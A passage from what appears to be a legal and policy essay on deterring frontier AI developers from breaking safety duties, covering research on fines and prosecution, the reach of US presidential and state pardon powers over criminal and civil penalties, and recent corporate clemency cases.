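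The usual explanation, which Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019) call "intuitively powerful", is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the teacher waiting until the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy.

California's maximum penalty of $1 million could have a similar effect. For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, that is proportionally like $1.50 for a household with an income of $60,000. Managers who saw their safety framework as a promise might start to see breaking it as a minor expense. The fine would not have this effect on managers who already treat safety rules as a cost, because they have no sense of obligation for it to weaken.

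When a French city fined parents for lateness at its municipal day-care centres, lateness fell, the opposite of the result in Haifa. The city had involved parents in planning the policy and explained that it was meant to spare the staff inconvenience. It also tied the fine to the parents' income and the length of the delay, and could exclude a child as a last resort. This was a single city, without the controlled design of the Israeli study, so we can't tell which feature mattered. Still, an AI law could copy most of them. Europe already ties its maximum fines to turnover, and an order to suspend training would be roughly equivalent to excluding a child.

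This matters for the claim that only a conviction can make clear to a company that no payment entitles it to break the law. The Haifa study supports the worry about small fines but didn't test a criminal penalty. The French experience suggests that a well-designed civil penalty may avoid the problem too.

### What managers say they would do

Researchers can also describe a hypothetical violation and ask people whether they would commit it. Such experiments can change one detail at a time, which real enforcement rarely allows. In 1996, Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson asked business students about price-fixing, bribery, false sales figures and illegal pollution. Students with strong moral objections said they would refuse almost regardless of the risks, while those with weaker objections paid more attention to the threat of sanctions, including informal ones such as losing colleagues'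 respect.

If real managers are similar, penalties matter mainly for the people whose consciences won't stop them. Consistent with this, *What Deters Crime?* (Mann, Garcia-Rada and colleagues, 2016) found that legal sanctions deterred people less than the prospect of feeling guilty, based on a survey about seven dishonest acts in China, Colombia, Germany, Portugal and the United States. But these were minor offences, and the respondents were not executives deciding whether to launch a product.

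In 1991, John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai interviewed the heads of 410 Australian nursing homes and compared their answers with the homes' compliance records. Managers who expected severe penalties were no more likely to comply. Their estimates of the chance of detection mattered slightly more.

People's own accounts of their behaviour probably exaggerate deterrence. Simpson and colleagues found stronger effects in studies based on such accounts than in studies based on official records. A manager who refuses to falsify a safety test may delay a launch and lose a bonus, while a student who only says she would refuse faces neither consequence.

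### Certainty and severity

Criminologists have much better data on street crime than on corporate crime. Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) concluded that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. He found that putting police where crime is common can prevent it, but that lengthening already long prison sentences does little to deter crime.

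The severity of penalties might matter more to companies than to street offenders. Many street offenders are young, drunk or acting on impulse, and few know what sentence they face. An AI developer can take weeks to decide whether to skip a test, and its lawyers can look up the maximum penalty in minutes.

Nagin's conclusion about severity also mostly concerns sentences that are already long. An AI executive who breaks a safety duty today usually faces no prison term for the breach itself. Facing one year in prison instead of none is likely to matter far more to such a person than facing 15 years instead of ten does to an armed robber. His review therefore supports spending money on detection, but gives little reason to dismiss the threat of prison.

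### Whether a conviction adds anything

None of these studies isolates the effect of the criminal label. Levine and his colleagues compared inspections with no inspections, Shimshack and Ward separated fines from inspections, and Johnson separated publicity from fines. Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson (2020) said in *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence*, a plan for updating the 2014 review, that researchers knew relatively little about whether prosecution deters companies better than civil litigation or regulation.

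To find out whether a conviction itself changes what companies do, a researcher would need to compare convicted and unconvicted companies that were otherwise similar, had committed the same violation, and had received the same publicity and similar financial penalties. Such comparisons are hard to find because prosecutors tend to choose the worst violations and prosecutions attract reporters. Simpson and colleagues therefore suggest that damage to a company's reputation may be the deterrent, rather than the prosecution itself.

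Figures on reoffending don't show whether sanctions deter companies. In 2021, the deputy U.S. attorney general, Lisa Monaco, said that between 10 and 20 per cent of significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the Justice Department before. Nobody knows how often these companies would have offended without the earlier settlements, and a bank with 200,000 employees has many more opportunities to offend than a small firm.

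Boeing's case is similarly hard to interpret. The company promised to improve its compliance programme in 2021 to avoid prosecution over its 737 MAX aircraft. In 2024, the Justice Department said Boeing had broken the agreement, and in November 2025 a judge dismissed the case at the department's request. Suspending the prosecution evidently didn't guarantee the promised reforms, but a conviction might not have either, as PG&E's case shows.

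There is also little evidence about prosecuting managers, which economic theory supports more strongly than prosecuting companies. *Jobs and Punishment* reports that individual prosecutions accompany only 27 per cent of corporate leniency agreements. The 2014 review found some signs that punishing companies deters financial crime better than punishing individuals, but these come from small groups of studies that measured different things, so they are weak evidence against prosecuting managers.

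### What carries over to AI developers

The evidence is most useful for routine duties, such as filing reports on time, keeping logs and submitting to audits. These resemble the duties in the pollution and workplace studies, because in both cases compliance is fairly cheap and an official can check it. If inspections and modest fines persuade paper mills to follow their permits, they will probably persuade AI developers to keep proper records.

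AI regulators also have an advantage over OSHA because they have far fewer companies to inspect. Johnson noted in his draft that OSHA and its state counterparts carried out 75,000 inspections in 2016 but reached less than 1 per cent of the eight million workplaces they covered. There are so few frontier developers that a single team could visit all of them every month. Publicity helped OSHA influence the many employers it could not inspect, but an AI regulator with the necessary legal powers and technical staff could inspect every developer.

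These findings apply much less clearly to a decision to release a dangerous model ahead of a rival. Fixing a guardrail might cost a few hundred dollars, while a month's lead could be worth billions to a developer. None of the studies measured how companies respond to fines when so much is at stake. For such decisions, legislators have to rely mainly on economic theory, which favours sanctions that can remove the gain or that fall on managers personally.

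Future data may not settle the question soon. Suppose five developers each commit a serious violation once every two years on average. Researchers would expect five violations over two years without a new law, and two or three if a law halved the rate. But even if the law had no effect, there would be about a 12 per cent chance of seeing two or fewer. Researchers would learn more quickly by counting frequent minor breaches, such as tests run without the required monitoring, though a law that prevents these might not prevent a catastrophe.

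## What a pardon can erase and what it cannot

A US president can cancel many of the sanctions that courts and regulators impose, although studies of deterrence mostly assume that sanctions last. Under Article II of the Constitution, the president can pardon "Offences against the United States" or grant a reprieve, which postpones a punishment. The only exception is impeachment. The president can also commute a sentence, shortening it but leaving the conviction in place, or cancel a fine, and can attach conditions to any of these acts. The president doesn't need the consent of Congress or the courts for any of this.

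The president can pardon only offenses "against the United States", which means federal offenses. Every American penalty written specifically for frontier AI safety duties is in state law, so no president can forgive one. A president could pardon federal crimes that might accompany a safety breach, such as hacking, lying to federal officials or destroying evidence. If Congress replaced the state duties with federal ones, the president could also pardon any breach that Congress made a crime.

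### Past offences and future ones

Augustus Garland was an Arkansas lawyer who served in the Confederate Congress. In 1865, President Andrew Johnson pardoned him for every offence arising from his part in the rebellion, although no court had convicted him of anything. According to the Supreme Court's *Ex parte Garland* (1866), the pardon would become void if he again acquired slaves. Congress had barred lawyers from the federal courts unless they swore that they had never supported the rebellion. The Court ruled five to four that Garland could practise without taking that oath.

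The pardon power covers "every offence known to the law", according to the opinion excerpted by Oxford University Press, and a president can use it as soon as someone has committed an offence. In 1974, President Gerald Ford pardoned Richard Nixon for any federal crimes Nixon might have committed in office, although nobody had charged him. If a developer's AI agents attack a hospital, the president can therefore pardon the developer's executives the next day, before investigators have interviewed anyone.

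A presidential pardon cannot cover future offences. Messing (2016), in *A New Power?*, gives the example of someone who illegally owns a wiretapping device. If the owner keeps the device after being pardoned, a new offence begins at once. Similarly, if a federal law made it a crime to test dangerous agents without monitoring them, a developer pardoned for one test would need another pardon for the next. Messing thinks a president could legally pardon the same offender every morning. No president has tried this, and Messing expects it would infuriate Congress.

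### Whether a president can pardon a company

In 1977, a sports company called Emprise, convicted of helping mobsters buy into a Las Vegas casino, asked President Jimmy Carter for a pardon. The director of the FBI thought companies were ineligible, the Justice Department disagreed, and neither offered any historical evidence. The White House agreed with the department but decided that Emprise didn't deserve a pardon (Stras, 2025, *Pardoning Corporations*).

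In March 2025, President Trump pardoned a company, HDR Global Trading, the owner of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. A former U.S. pardon attorney told The Intercept (2025) that, as far as she knew, no president had fully pardoned a corporation before.

Stras thinks the text of the Constitution leaves the question open. In 1833, Chief Justice John Marshall defined a pardon as an act that spares "the individual on whom it is bestowed", and American courts usually take "individual" to mean a human being. But other definitions from the period refer to forgiving an offence without saying who committed it. Stras therefore relies on English history, as the U.S. Supreme Court usually does in pardon cases. An English statute of 1461 confirmed earlier kings' pardons to corporate bodies, and later pardons covered the City of London and the Massachusetts Bay Company. Some of his evidence comes from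 general pardons that Parliament enacted, which reveal less about what a king could do alone, but no one has produced as much evidence for the opposite view.

In The Hill, law professor Kimberly Wehle objects to pardoning companies because English kings used pardons to spare people who were too poor to pay a fine or who faced execution for a minor crime. A company can't be hanged or jailed. This is a good reason for presidents not to pardon companies, but it doesn't show that they lack the power to do so.

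A company and its managers are separate legal persons, so pardoning one does not pardon the others. Trump issued separate pardons to three of BitMEX's founders and an employee. If a president pardoned only an AI company, prosecutors could still charge the executive who ordered a false report.

### Contempt of court

During Prohibition, a federal district court ordered Philip Grossman to stop selling alcohol at his business in Chicago. He kept selling it, and a judge sentenced him to a year in prison and a $1,000 fine for contempt. President Calvin Coolidge cancelled the prison term on condition that Grossman pay the fine. Grossman paid, but the district court sent him to prison anyway.

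In *Ex parte Grossman*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1925) held that a president can forgive criminal contempt, which punishes someone for having disobeyed a court, and ordered Grossman's release. Civil contempt instead protects the other party to a case. The Court found that English kings had never been able to interfere with the part of an order that secured "the rights of the injured suitor".

Suppose a developer's AI agents hack a company's systems, and the company persuades a federal judge to order the developer to monitor the agents. If the developer refuses and the judge fines it $1 million a day until it complies, no pardon can stop the fines. If the judge instead imposes a single $50 million fine for past disobedience, the fine is probably a punishment for criminal contempt, and the president could cancel it. The order to monitor the agents would still remain in force. Trump pardoned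 Joe Arpaio, a former Arizona sheriff, for criminal contempt in 2017, but the sheriff's office still had to obey the court's orders and work with its monitor.

The distinction protects a private company or a state that has won a court order. It offers less protection when the federal government is the plaintiff, because the president can usually have its lawyers drop the case.

### Fines, restitution and forfeited property

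Suppose a federal court convicts a developer and fines it $300 million. The court also orders the developer to give up $40 million of profits and pay $50 million in restitution, which is compensation for victims. The developer pays $100 million of the fine and $20 million of the restitution. The president then grants a full pardon.

| Money | Effect of the pardon |
|---|---|
| $200 million of the fine, unpaid | The developer no longer owes it |
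| $100 million of the fine, already in the Treasury | The government keeps it unless Congress has authorised a refund |
| $40 million of forfeited profits | The developer can probably recover it if the court still holds it, but not if it has reached the Treasury |
| $20 million of restitution, paid | The victims keep it |
| $30 million of restitution, unpaid | Unsettled |

The rule about the Treasury comes from the Supreme Court's *Knote v. United States* (1877). The government had confiscated and sold John Knote's property during the Civil War. On Christmas Day 1868, President Johnson pardoned everyone who had taken part in the rebellion, and Knote asked for the proceeds of the sale. The Court refused because a pardon could not take away rights others had already acquired, and because under the Constitution money can leave the Treasury only if Congress has appropriated it.

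Other former rebels did get their money back, because the government had taken their property under a different statute. In *United States v. Klein* (1871), the Supreme Court treated the government as a trustee for the owners of captured and abandoned property. Owners who had accepted a pardon and kept their oath of loyalty could claim the proceeds. Congress had tried to prevent this in 1870 by forbidding courts to accept pardons as evidence, but the Court struck the restriction down. So although Congress can decline to refund a fine, it can't order judges to ignore a pardon.

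Stras notes that federal officials must usually deposit a fine within three days of receiving it. A pardon is therefore worth much more to a company that has not yet paid. HDR had 60 days to pay a $100 million fine, and Trump pardoned it around the end of that period. Stras could not establish whether it had paid by then. This rule rewards companies for paying late, although those that miss a court's deadline risk being held in contempt.

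Restitution is harder to classify. It is part of a criminal sentence, which suggests that the president can cancel whatever remains unpaid, and some recent clemency grants have expressly done so. But it compensates the victims, who could argue that the court's order gave them a right to the money. Stras reports that courts order about a third of convicted companies to pay restitution, averaging almost $96 million. If the president grants the pardon before sentencing, the court never orders restitution, and the victims have to sue for compensation.

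### The dispute over civil penalties

No court has directly decided whether a president can forgive a federal civil penalty. If Congress created duties for frontier developers, it would probably enforce many of them with civil penalties, which can be very large. BP agreed in 2015 to pay a record $5.5 billion in federal penalties for polluting the Gulf of Mexico.

Messing argues that the president has this power. Since a president can pardon a farmer who has committed treason and murdered federal officials, he says, it would be bizarre if the president couldn't also cancel the farmer's $117.11 fine for growing too much wheat, the penalty at issue in a famous 1942 case.

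His main argument is historical. English kings forgave many offences that would probably lead only to a civil penalty today. Charles I gave a conditional pardon to the royal printers, who owed £300 for botching an edition of the Bible. He also cut a £98,000 fine by more than 80 per cent for a lord who had fuelled his ironworks with trees reserved for the navy. George Washington pardoned people who had been fined, but not sentenced to prison, for breaking trade embargoes.

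Messing also examines how the pardon clause was drafted. Charles Pinckney's first draft let the president grant "pardons and reprieves" without mentioning offences or crimes. Alexander Hamilton's version covered "all offences except treason". A committee that included Hamilton added the final wording, which also uses "offences", in September 1787. The Constitution uses "crimes" elsewhere, so Messing infers that "offences" meant something broader. A leading English legal treatise of 1786 supports this reading, because it used "offence" for wrongs that led only to a payment, such as a town's failure to catch a killer who escaped in daylight.

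This evidence has weaknesses, most of which Messing acknowledges. Eighteenth-century law did not divide offences into civil and criminal, so nobody then could have asked whether a pardon covered civil offences. Several framers of the Constitution used "offence" and "crime" interchangeably. Many of the broadest English pardons had Parliament's approval.

Messing and his opponents disagree about what should count as the historical equivalent of a civil penalty. Messing looks at the conduct, arguing that if a king could forgive someone for fouling a river, a president should be able to forgive a polluter today, even though Congress now calls the penalty civil. His opponents can reply that the king was forgiving a public wrong under a system that had no separate civil track. When Congress chooses a civil penalty, it gives up prison and condemnation, and it may also take the matter outside the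 pardon power.

The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Grossman* that the Fifth Amendment's wording does not determine what "offences" means in the Pardon Clause. The Court's later holding in *Hudson*, that a civil penalty does not count as punishment for an "offence" under the Fifth Amendment, therefore does not settle the question in the opponents' favor.

### Officials who could remit penalties

Congress has long let officials other than the president forgive money penalties. A 1797 act gave this power to the secretary of the Treasury, and the Supreme Court held in *Dorsheimer v. United States* (1868) that no court could review the secretary's decisions.

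In *The Laura* (1885), an informer sued to collect penalties for a steamship that had carried too many passengers, but the secretary remitted the penalties before trial. The informer argued that Congress had unconstitutionally given away the president's power. The Supreme Court upheld the remission, partly because officials had been granting such relief for nearly a century.

Both sides can use *The Laura*. Those who argued against the remission assumed that the president could have forgiven these penalties. The federal Circuit Court that first heard the case had agreed, writing that the pardon power "has always been construed" to cover fines, penalties and forfeitures owed to the United States. In *United States v. Lancaster* (1821), the Circuit Court had considered a presidential pardon of a penalty for breaking an embargo. The customs officers kept their share because the pardon forgave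 only what was due to the government. However, Messing concedes that *The Laura* arose from a criminal statute. Also, if presidents could already forgive every penalty, Congress had a less obvious reason to give the Treasury the same power, though it may have wanted to spare the president hundreds of small cases.

The Supreme Court's remarks about the meaning of "pardon" are just as inconclusive. In *Ex parte Wells* (1855), it observed that in ordinary speech the word includes the remission of a money penalty, but added that the word had different meanings in law.

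The executive branch has not been consistent either. In an 1830 opinion quoted in a CIA legal memo, Attorney General John Berrien called the pardoning power "coextensive with the power to punish", apart from impeachment and contempt. That seems to include civil penalties meant to punish. But the Justice Department later wrote on its website that the power covers only criminal convictions. When Messing asked the Office of the Pardon Attorney about this in 2014, it replied that its policy was to reject applications concerning civil violations, but declined to say whether the president could grant them.

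Most authorities still take the narrower view. Marshall wrote of forgiving a "crime", and Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote in *Grossman* that clemency relieves mistakes and undue harshness in the criminal law. Neither case involved a civil penalty, so these remarks do not bind later courts. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Pardons* also restricts the power to federal crimes. Stras advises Congress to replace corporate crimes with civil violations if it wants penalties that no president can pardon. He accepts that the *Grossman* rule might be wrong but doubts that the Court will reconsider it.

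Messing's historical evidence is stronger than the brief remarks on the other side, but a judge could easily follow those remarks anyway. It may be a long time before a case arises. The Hill's opinion article *The Constitution empowers the president to pardon civil offenses* noted that Trump had not yet tried to use the power this way. If he did, federal lawyers would presumably stop collecting the penalty, and it is hard to see who else would have the right to sue. The company would still risk a later administration declaring the pardon invalid and asking a court to enforce the penalty.

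### What states and victims can still do

A federal pardon does not prevent a state from prosecuting the same conduct. In 2015, police in Alabama found a gun in the car of Terance Gamble, whose earlier robbery conviction made it illegal for him to have one. He pleaded guilty in state court. Federal prosecutors then charged him over the same gun, which added nearly three years to his time in prison. In *Gamble v. United States* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the second conviction by seven votes to two. It reasoned that an offence is a breach of a particular government's law, so Gamble had committed two offences. The same rule lets a state prosecute after the federal government has, so Arizona could continue its criminal investigation of AI companies even if the president pardoned all of them.

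A state can choose to give defendants more protection than this. New York prosecutors charged Paul Manafort, Trump's former campaign chairman, with mortgage fraud after federal courts had dealt with much of the same conduct. In 2019 a New York judge dismissed the charges under the state's own rule against repeated prosecutions. Trump pardoned Manafort for his federal crimes the next year, and neither government punished him further. New York had changed its law in October 2019 to let the state prosecute some people after a presidential pardon, mainly those with ties to the president. An AI executive without such ties might not be covered.

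California generally forbids its prosecutors to try someone for an act if a federal court has already convicted or acquitted that person of it. If the president pardons an executive after a federal conviction, the conviction may therefore prevent California from prosecuting the executive for the same act. If the president grants the pardon before any trial, California can still prosecute.

A presidential pardon never cancels state civil penalties, so it could not end Bonta's suit against OpenAI or remove a penalty under SB 53. Victims can also still claim damages, because a pardon forgives offences against the United States, not injuries to private parties. Messing cites a case in which a man pardoned by a governor for an assault still had to pay his victim punitive damages. A pardon before trial can make such a claim harder to win, though, because victims can often use a criminal conviction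 as proof in their own case. Without a conviction, they have to gather the evidence themselves.

### Testimony after a pardon

Presidents have tried to use pardons to make people talk. In 1914, George Burdick, an editor at the *New York Tribune*, refused to tell a grand jury who had leaked information about customs fraud, saying that his answers might incriminate him. President Woodrow Wilson pardoned him to remove this excuse, but Burdick rejected the pardon and still refused to answer. In *Burdick v. United States* (1915), the U.S. Supreme Court held that he could do both. The Court weakened the right to reject a pardon in 1927, when it held that a president could reduce a death sentence to life imprisonment without the prisoner's consent.

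An engineer who accepted a pardon for federal crimes related to an AI attack could still stay silent if Arizona might prosecute over the same attack. To make the engineer testify, investigators would need either the state to rule out a prosecution or a formal grant of immunity, which binds state as well as federal prosecutors. A pardoned witness also has to tell the truth, because lying under oath would be a new offence that the pardon doesn't cover.

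### Governors

A governor can forgive only violations of that state's law. Unlike a president, the governors of California and New York could not pardon an AI executive before a trial, because California's constitution allows a pardon "after sentence" and New York's "after conviction". Both governors must report their grants of clemency to the legislature. In California, anyone with two felony convictions also needs a recommendation from the state's Supreme Court.

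This wording gives the two governors no obvious power to pardon a civil penalty, because a company that owes one has no conviction or sentence. Presidential and gubernatorial pardons therefore do not cover the penalties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Either state could still settle a case for less than the full amount.

It is less clear whether governors can pardon companies. Alaska's governor pardoned one, Whitewater Engineering, with four days left in his term. The company had been convicted of negligently causing a man's death and still owed the state about $250,000. Stras lists California among the states whose clemency statutes use words that probably include companies, such as "person" or "applicant". He also thinks legislatures in many states, including California and New York, could make companies ineligible for pardons. That seems doubtful in these two states, because their constitutions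 mention only laws about how to apply for one.

In Florida, which is also investigating OpenAI, the governor needs the approval of two cabinet members to grant a pardon. One of the cabinet's three members is the attorney general, so the official who prosecuted a company could vote on whether to pardon it.

### Britain and the European Union

In the United Kingdom, the monarch grants pardons under the royal prerogative of mercy on the advice of ministers, which for England and Wales means the justice secretary. In *R v Foster* (1984), the Court of Appeal held that a pardon removes the penalties but not the conviction, which only an appeal court can quash. Ministers normally consider a pardon only after a conviction, and the Bill of Rights of 1689 prevents the Crown from suspending a law in advance. An 1859 act lets the Crown cancel financial penalties, but only those imposed on convicted offenders,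 so it would not cover a regulator's civil fine on an AI company.

The European Union has no head of state who can grant pardons, and its treaties contain no pardon clause. The Court of Justice can reduce or cancel a fine under the AI Act, but this is judicial review rather than clemency. The Commission can also amend its own decisions. In 2011, it cut a cartel fine on the steelmaker ArcelorMittal from about €276 million to about €46 million.

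A national president or prime minister can't remit a Commission fine. The fine is enforceable in every member state, and under the EU treaties only the Court of Justice can suspend its enforcement. The fines that member states impose under Article 99 depend on national law, so the power to remit them could vary by country.

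## How the prospect of clemency changes civil and criminal deterrence

Managers who expect a pardon have less to fear from a conviction, so clemency can weaken deterrence long before any president grants it. The expected sanction therefore needs one more factor:

Expected sanction = chance of detection × chance of a case × chance of success × size of the sanction × chance that the sanction survives clemency

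Suppose Congress makes a serious safety breach a federal crime with a fine of $1 billion, and the first three chances multiply to 5 per cent. Without clemency, the expected fine is $50 million. If the developer thinks it has a 40 per cent chance of a pardon, the expected fine falls to $30 million. No president can forgive a state civil penalty, so a $600 million penalty with the same 5 per cent chance also has an expected value of $30 million.

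The higher standard of proof in criminal cases can weaken deterrence as much as pardons do. If it cut the overall chance of the criminal fine from 5 per cent to 3 per cent, the expected fine would be $30 million even if presidents never pardoned anyone. With a 40 per cent chance of a pardon as well, the expected fine would be $18 million, and a civil penalty of $360 million would deter as much. That is still far more than the state AI laws allow, and California would have to prove 360 separate violations of SB 53 to collect it.

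For most companies, a 40 per cent chance of clemency is much too high. Defiance.News' *Trump is pardoning entire corporations now*, an opinion post, cites a Bloomberg count of nine companies that had received clemency by July 2026. Federal courts sentence about 100 organisations a year, so a typical convicted company probably has less than a 10 per cent chance, which would take less than $5 million off the expected fine. A frontier developer's chance could be higher, because its chief executive may know the president personally. Trump called a pardon for Nvidia's chief executive an option before anyone had charged the executive. Deterrence also depends on how likely managers think clemency is, and they may overestimate it.

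### Costs that a pardon does not refund

A prosecuted company loses money before any pardon arrives. Suppose the developer has a 10 per cent chance of facing charges and prosecutors win half their cases, which keeps the overall chance of conviction at 5 per cent. The developer spends $50 million on lawyers and loses $100 million of business because of the charges. A pardon after the trial returns neither sum, so they add $15 million to the expected sanction and bring it to $45 million. If the state's civil suit also costs $50 million to defend but loses the developer only $50 million of business, it adds $10 million, for a total of $40 million, so the criminal case now deters slightly more.

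An early pardon reverses this result. If the president pardons the developer before anyone charges it, as Ford did for Nixon, the developer also avoids the trial and most of the bad publicity. A 40 per cent chance of such a pardon cuts the full $65 million to $39 million, just below the civil case. The comparison also assumes that criminal charges frighten customers more than a civil suit does, and there is no direct evidence for that in the research on publicity.

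A president also cannot give back time already served in prison, but a pardon granted beforehand avoids it. In the earlier example, an executive stood to gain a $1 million bonus by skipping a safety step, but the threat of two years in prison carried a larger expected cost of $1.2 million. A 40 per cent chance of a pardon before prison reduces that expected cost to $720,000, which is less than the bonus. Any chance above about 17 per cent would bring it below $1 million.

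Some recipients go to prison before they are pardoned. Troy Lake, a diesel mechanic whom Trump pardoned in 2025, had already served seven months, according to Jalopnik's *Trump Pardons Diesel Tuner Convicted Of Violating The Clean Air Act*. If the executive expects to serve seven months before a pardon, the expected cost rises to about $860,000, which is still less than the bonus.

Pardons can also undo some of the public condemnation that Slabe values in a conviction. Axios' *Trump pardons Nikola founder Trevor Milton* (2025) reports that Milton, founder of the electric-truck company Nikola, said his pardon was about every American "railroaded by the government". Customers and investors who believe this will not think worse of him for his conviction, and some may think better of him.

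### Clemency since 2025

A jury convicted Milton in 2022 of lying to investors about his company's technology. For one video, the company towed a Nikola truck up a hill and let it roll down, which made it look as if it were driving along a highway, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Pardoned Him. Now He Won't Have to Pay Back $660 Million*. A judge sentenced Milton to four years in prison, but he remained free while he appealed. In March 2025, prosecutors urged the judge to make him pay shareholders $680 million in restitution. Trump pardoned him two weeks later, before the judge had ruled on restitution, so the judge could no longer order it.

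One of the shareholders, a Salt Lake City businessman who had invested more than $100,000, had given up hope of recovering it well before the pardon, according to *Trump's pardons wipe out payments to defrauded victims* (Reinhard and Schaffer, 2025). In September 2025, however, a bankruptcy judge rejected Milton's attempt to use the pardon to save nearly $70 million in claims against Nikola, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Nikola CEO's Trump Pardon Defense Nixed by Bankruptcy Court* (2025).

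Trump issued the BitMEX pardons in the same week as Milton's. Prosecutors had charged the company's three founders more than four years earlier, in 2020, and each had agreed to forfeit $10 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Pardons BitMEX Crypto Exchange Co-Founder Arthur Hayes* (2025). Trump also ended the probation of Ozy Media, a failed media start-up, and released it from paying fines or restitution, according to The Intercept. Wehle argued in The Hill that the BitMEX pardon signaled to other companies that they need not worry about accountability for financial crimes, at least in cryptocurrency.

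A company evidently does not have to be large or famous to receive a pardon. On 3 July 2026, Trump pardoned 11 people, nine of whom had helped drivers bypass emissions controls, and three small Michigan companies that had disabled the controls on hundreds of semi-trucks. A court had fined the participants in that scheme a total of $1.8 million, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump pardons Michigan companies, people for Clean Air Act violations*.

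In August 2026, House Judiciary Democrats estimated that clemency in Trump's second term had erased nearly $1.7 billion in restitution, fines and forfeitures, up from $1.3 billion in June 2025. They say that his first-term clemency usually left financial penalties in force. Their report is openly partisan, and the total probably overstates what victims lost. If it includes the $680 million that prosecutors sought from Milton, no court had ordered payment of about 40 per cent of it. Many other offenders could never have paid. In 2018, the U.S. Government Accountability Office found that federal prosecutors considered $100 billion of the $110 billion in outstanding restitution uncollectible. But Milton might have been able to pay, since Forbes had estimated his fortune at $1.1 billion in 2021, and so might most AI executives facing a large fine.

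Trump says many of the people he pardons were victims of a politicised Justice Department. He said the Biden administration had "persecuted" six of the July recipients for "fixing their car", and he has claimed Milton's real offence was supporting him. The White House said the July pardons had "relieved consumers" of regulatory burdens, according to AP's *Trump pardons former Abramoff partner, 9 people convicted of violating vehicle emissions* (2026). Treene and Maher's *Trump pardons 11 people, including several for Clean Air Act violations* reports that White House lawyers review most applications with the Justice Department before they reach the president. House Democrats reply that money and access count for more than merit in this process.

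Milton and his wife gave $1.8 million to Trump's re-election campaign shortly before the 2024 election. That does not prove that the donation bought the pardon, but even a widespread belief that donations can secure pardons would weaken deterrence. If a developer thought it could reliably escape a $1 billion fine by spending $5 million on donations and lobbyists, the fine would in effect be $5 million. If the overall chance of being fined were 5 per cent, the expected sanction would fall from $50 million to $250,000.

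### Truck emissions

Truck emissions rules are the closest comparison to AI safety duties. The Clean Air Act forbids defeat devices, software or hardware that disables a vehicle's pollution controls. The violation is technical and outsiders rarely notice it. The federal government has used both civil penalties and prosecutions against it.

Between the 2020 and 2023 fiscal years, the government completed 172 civil cases over these devices, with penalties of $55.5 million, and 17 criminal cases, with fines of $5.6 million, according to The National Law Review. The average was about $323,000 per civil case and $329,000 per criminal case. Criminal cases therefore brought in little more money each, but they also led to convictions, probation and some prison terms.

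On 21 January 2026, the Justice Department announced that it would stop prosecuting people for tampering with vehicles' onboard diagnostic systems but would still pursue civil enforcement "when appropriate", according to Guillén (2026), in *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions 'defeat devices'*. Most of the defendants who benefited that year didn't need a pardon, because the change affected nearly two dozen pending criminal matters, a figure from Sidley (2026), a law firm that had campaigned for the change.

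Rudy's Performance Parts, a North Carolina company, faced both civil and criminal enforcement. It sold or installed more than 250,000 defeat devices between 2014 and 2019, according to EPA, the federal environmental regulator. In 2024, the company and its owner, Aaron Rudolf, agreed to a civil penalty of $7 million, or less than $28 per device. They also received criminal fines totaling about $3 million, and a judge put Rudolf on probation for three years, according to the Justice Department's *North Carolina Auto Parts Seller and Its Owner*. In March 2026, a court ended the company's probation and cancelled any criminal fines it still owed, as its lawyers at Sidley had requested. Prosecutors did not object. Trump pardoned Rudolf in July. The ruling and the pardon applied to the criminal case, not the civil settlement.

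Civil enforcement continued after the January order, at least on a small scale. On 30 March, an EPA regional office filed a settlement in which a repair shop agreed to pay $31,328, according to AI Analytics' *Northwest Autohaus (ESA) (CAA Mobile)*. In June, the EPA posted a settlement with another shop, after warning it that refusing to settle could mean penalties of up to $59,114 per violation, according to the EPA's *STM Tuning Expedited Settlement Agreement and Final Order* (2026). The $31,328 penalty is about a tenth of the earlier civil average, but both were expedited settlements, which the EPA uses for simpler cases. Two settlements can't show whether civil enforcement as a whole has weakened. The EPA has also adopted a "Compliance First" policy, which favours helping companies comply over penalising them.

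The emissions cases somewhat support the claim that civil penalties survive political change better than criminal ones. But the administration kept the civil cases by choice. It has been less protective of other civil penalties, and the Spokesman-Review notes that the federal government has eliminated all fines for breaking its fuel-economy rules. The defendants in the emissions cases were also mostly small businesses with little political influence, and the same officials might treat one of the country's most valuable AI companies quite differently.

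### Dropping a federal civil case

Even if a president can't pardon a civil violation, the president's appointees can stop pursuing it. On 11 September 2025, the SEC dropped its civil case against Milton "in the exercise of its discretion" (SEC, *Trevor R. Milton*, 2025). It dismissed the case with prejudice, so it can't bring the same claims again. A week later, it used nearly identical words to drop a case against Devon Archer, who had also been pardoned (SEC, *Devon D. Archer*, 2025). The SEC didn't explain any change in the evidence or the public interest in either announcement.

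A case about computer security is closer to AI. Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in software made by SolarWinds, and in 2023 the SEC accused the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, of misleading investors about its defences. The agency dismissed the case with prejudice in November 2025, according to McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025). The dismissal may have had little to do with politics, because a judge had thrown out most of the claims in 2024. Outsiders often can't tell whether officials dropped a case because it was weak or because the defendant had political connections.

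Powerful defendants do not always escape enforcement. The SEC sued Elon Musk, who runs an AI company, six days before Trump took office, for being late to report that he had bought a large stake in Twitter. In May 2026, it proposed a final judgment against Musk's trust for the late report, according to the SEC's *Elon Musk and Elon Musk Revocable Trust Dated July 22, 2003* (2026). The case is encouraging for a law that requires incident reports, though a settlement with a trust puts less pressure on its owner than a judgment against him personally.

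Non-enforcement lowers the chance that officials bring a case or win it, and the expected sanction already depends on both. If a developer thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that officials will drop a federal civil case for political reasons, the expected value of a $600 million penalty falls from $30 million to $18 million. If officials instead settle every case for $60 million, the expected penalty is only $3 million. Penalties for federal crimes are even more exposed to leniency, because officials can drop the prosecution and the president can pardon anyone who is convicted.

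A pardon is more permanent than a decision not to sue. Federal law generally allows five years to bring a criminal charge or to seek a civil penalty. For the Hugging Face attack, that period runs until July 2031, about two and a half years after Trump's term ends, so his successor could still bring a case that his officials had ignored. A pardon would rule out a later federal prosecution, and a dismissal with prejudice would prevent the government from refiling the claims it covers.

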